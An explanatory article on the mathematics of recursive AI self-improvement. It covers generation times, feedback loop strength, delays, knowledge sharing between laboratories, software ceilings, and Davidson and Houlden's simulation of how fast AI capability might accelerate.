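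If every generation takes three months, only four fit into a year, and each multiplies A by a finite amount. A therefore can't reach a singularity, where it would become infinite in finite time, however large the gains become and even if its doubling time approaches zero. For example, if successive generations multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256, A rises about 33,000-fold in a year, and its doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, then 0.75, then 0.375.

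Ord proves that a path made up of separate generations has a singularity only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and A becomes infinite even if each adds only a single point. If the nth generation instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time has no limit, so no gain per generation, however large, can produce a singularity. The millionth generation would take about half a minute and finish about 14 years after the start.

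Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions within seconds, but he expects this to stop helping soon if the underlying model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

Suppose that in the running example each generation doubles A and none can take less than three months. The first ten doublings go as before, with the time per doubling falling from 12 months to 3.4. Every later doubling takes three months. Acceleration therefore ends after 5.8 years, when A is about 1,000 times its starting level, and growth is exponential from then on.

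| Time since the start | A with no minimum generation time | A with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 7 years | 140,000 | 29,000 |
| 7.7 years | infinite | 200,000 |
| 10 years | | 120 million |

After 5.8 years, the model's research effort could still grow faster than problems get harder, but it can no longer shorten the generations or get more than a doubling from each. Growth is then still 16-fold a year. Ord points out that even without further acceleration, progress at ten times the human-only rate fits a decade of human-only research into a year.

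### From one development cycle to the next

A minimum generation time limits an acceleration late on, but delays also make it harder to detect at the start. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* represents the loop by a recursive reproduction number, similar to the number of people that each patient infects in an epidemic:

reproduction number = (potential gain × share that gets through) / rise in difficulty

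The potential gain is the percentage by which research could speed up when AI gets 1% better. The share that gets through is the part of this gain that remains after testing, training and deployment and helps to build the next system. The rise in difficulty is the percentage by which the remaining problems get harder when AI gets 1% better.

If the potential gain is 2%, the share is 60% and the rise in difficulty is 1%, the reproduction number is 1.2, so each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If AI then writes code faster than people can review it and the share falls to 40%, the reproduction number drops to 0.8, even though the AI is as capable as before. In the research equation, the reproduction number equals the loop strength, s, and the rise in difficulty equals β.

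The paper adds a delay, τ, between an improvement in AI and its effect on research. Just above the threshold, the pace of progress rises each year by about

v × β × (s − 1) / (1 + v × β × s × τ)

where v is the current rate of progress. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so v is 1.10 log points, with β at 1, s at 1.2 and a delay of half a year. The result is 0.22 / 1.66, or about 0.13, so progress gets roughly 14% faster each year. Without the delay it would get 25% faster. A change that small would be lost in the noise of current data, so a laboratory could be above the threshold for some time before anyone saw an acceleration.

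More staff or chips would raise v and make the acceleration easier to see, but however high v gets, the yearly rise cannot exceed ln(s)/τ, which is 0.36 log points here, or 44%. Halving the delay τ doubles this limit to 0.73 log points.

#### Sharing between laboratories

A group of laboratories can be above the threshold for self-sustaining progress even if each of them alone is below it. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI at any one of three laboratories leads to a further 0.6% improvement there and 0.25% at each of the others. If all three improve by 1%, each improves by another 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1% in the next round. This is the same eigenvalue condition as for software and chips, with laboratories in place of technologies. Someone who measured only the internal loop at each laboratory would find 0.6 and wrongly conclude that progress could not sustain itself.

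*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares a few such networks in a simulation. Laboratories that shared freely, but put in a fifth less research effort, took 2.8 years to go from 50% to 80% of the highest attainable capability. Laboratories that kept most of their advances to themselves took 6.1 years, although their delays were shorter. The link strengths are invented, and nobody has measured how much one laboratory's discoveries speed up research at another. Some of the benefit passes between laboratories through published papers, staff who change employers and AI models that competitors can use.

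### A ceiling on software

An acceleration also slows as software approaches the best performance possible on the available chips. A simple way to represent this is to multiply the growth rate by the fraction of possible doublings still to come. If A can double at most 20 times, a gain of about a millionfold, the running example becomes

growth rate of A = starting rate × A^0.2 × (1 − n/20)

where n is the number of doublings so far and A starts at 1. The factor A^0.2 comes from the loop, and the last factor comes from the ceiling.

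| Doublings so far | Time since the start | Growth rate, relative to the start | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 4.4 years | 1.5 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 7.4 years | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 10 years | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| 18 | 12 years | 1.2 | 0.70 |
| 19 | 13 years | 0.7 | 0.49 |

The loop strength starts at 1.12 instead of 1.2 because the ceiling makes progress slightly harder from the beginning. It falls below one after about 13 doublings, when growth is 2.1 times as fast as at the start. The loop is self-sustaining until then, but in total it produces a one-off gain of about a millionfold.

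The peak growth rate depends heavily on the height of the ceiling. If A could rise by a factor of 10^16 instead of a million, the same formula would give a peak growth rate almost 80 times the starting rate. Nobody knows where the ceiling is. Ord lists several reasons progress might stop well short of the best possible intelligence. For example, an ideal neural network may still be much worse than some other kind of AI, and the training data may lack information that some skills require.

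A loop can also have a lasting effect even if it exceeds the threshold only briefly, or never. In the illustrative scenarios of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, AI takes 96 years to reach 80% of the highest attainable capability without feedback. This falls to 74 years with a loop that stays below the threshold, and to 25 years with one that rises slightly above it but falls back before AI is halfway to that maximum.

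### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden combine these factors in the simulation they published in 2025. It begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and it holds computing power fixed from then on. The results depend mainly on three inputs, which they draw at random from wide ranges:

- the initial speed-up in software progress, from 2-fold to 32-fold
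- the returns to research, r, from 0.4 to 3.6
- the distance to the limits of software, from 6 to 16 factors of ten

As software nears its limits, r falls and progress slows down.

The initial speed-up is much smaller than the increase in research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could already run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (plausible range 2 million to 200 million), if expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than current models. If the company employs 2,000 researchers, 20 million is a 10,000-fold increase. If experiments stay fixed, labour has a weight of one third and σ is one, research effort rises 22-fold. Software progress then becomes 22 times as fast if λ is 1, or 4.6 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

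Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress means the amount that software and computing power together have recently produced in a year. They assume that software supplied half of that, so achieving three years of total progress by software alone would take six years of software progress at the recent rate.

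The 60% is not the probability that r exceeds one, because much of it doesn't require a self-sustaining acceleration. If the initial speed-up is eightfold, near the middle of their range on a logarithmic scale, and r is exactly one, the pace stays constant after the jump and six years of software progress takes nine months. At the same pace, ten years of total progress would take two and a half years, so fitting it into one year requires a larger initial jump or further acceleration.

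The distance to the limits is the most speculative of the three inputs. In the LessWrong comments on the Forethought paper, one of its authors says they asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's, then had others review the answers. He agrees that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would make the most dramatic explosions more likely. Extending the range further down would also make small explosions more likely.

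### What to measure in each cycle

Someone who wants to know how long an acceleration can last should measure the time per development cycle and the gain per cycle separately. The doubling time combines them:

doubling time = generation time / number of doublings per generation

Two invented laboratories show what this hides. Their doubling times are identical in all three generations.

| Generation | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Doubling time at both |
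|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold gain in 6 months | 3-fold gain in 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 2 | 3-fold gain in 4 months | 5.2-fold gain in 6 months | 2.5 months |
| 3 | 3-fold gain in 3 months | 9-fold gain in 6 months | 1.9 months |

Laboratory A's acceleration ends when it cannot train and test models any faster, while Laboratory B's ends when its gains stop growing. Without shorter cycles, Laboratory B can never have a singularity. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training in which a program can check the model's answers. Chan and colleagues also want governments and outside auditors to receive data on how much lengthy training runs and experiments slow progress.

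An observer should also track whether loop strength falls as A rises. In the table for the millionfold ceiling, the growth rate rises by half over the first five doublings and by a third over the next five. After five more, it is no higher than it was after ten. The increases shrink while progress is still accelerating, so an observer could use them as an early warning that the acceleration will end. In a real laboratory, the observer would first have to remove the effect of new chips.

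Some measures of AI capability can rise towards infinity without a dramatic change in what the AI can do. If a system's error rate on a set of tasks falls from 1% of steps to 0.1%, the average time between its mistakes rises tenfold. If the rate falls to zero, the time becomes infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord warns that METR's time horizons behave somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would not show that AI could learn from a few examples or have original ideas, so a sharp acceleration in time horizons is poor evidence of an explosion in AI capability generally.

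Even good measurements cover only the range of A that a laboratory has already passed through. A loop strength of 1.2 over five doublings is evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration, but a bottleneck may appear in the sixth. Conversely, according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a new model design or training method can raise the ceiling and start another acceleration after the previous one has faded.
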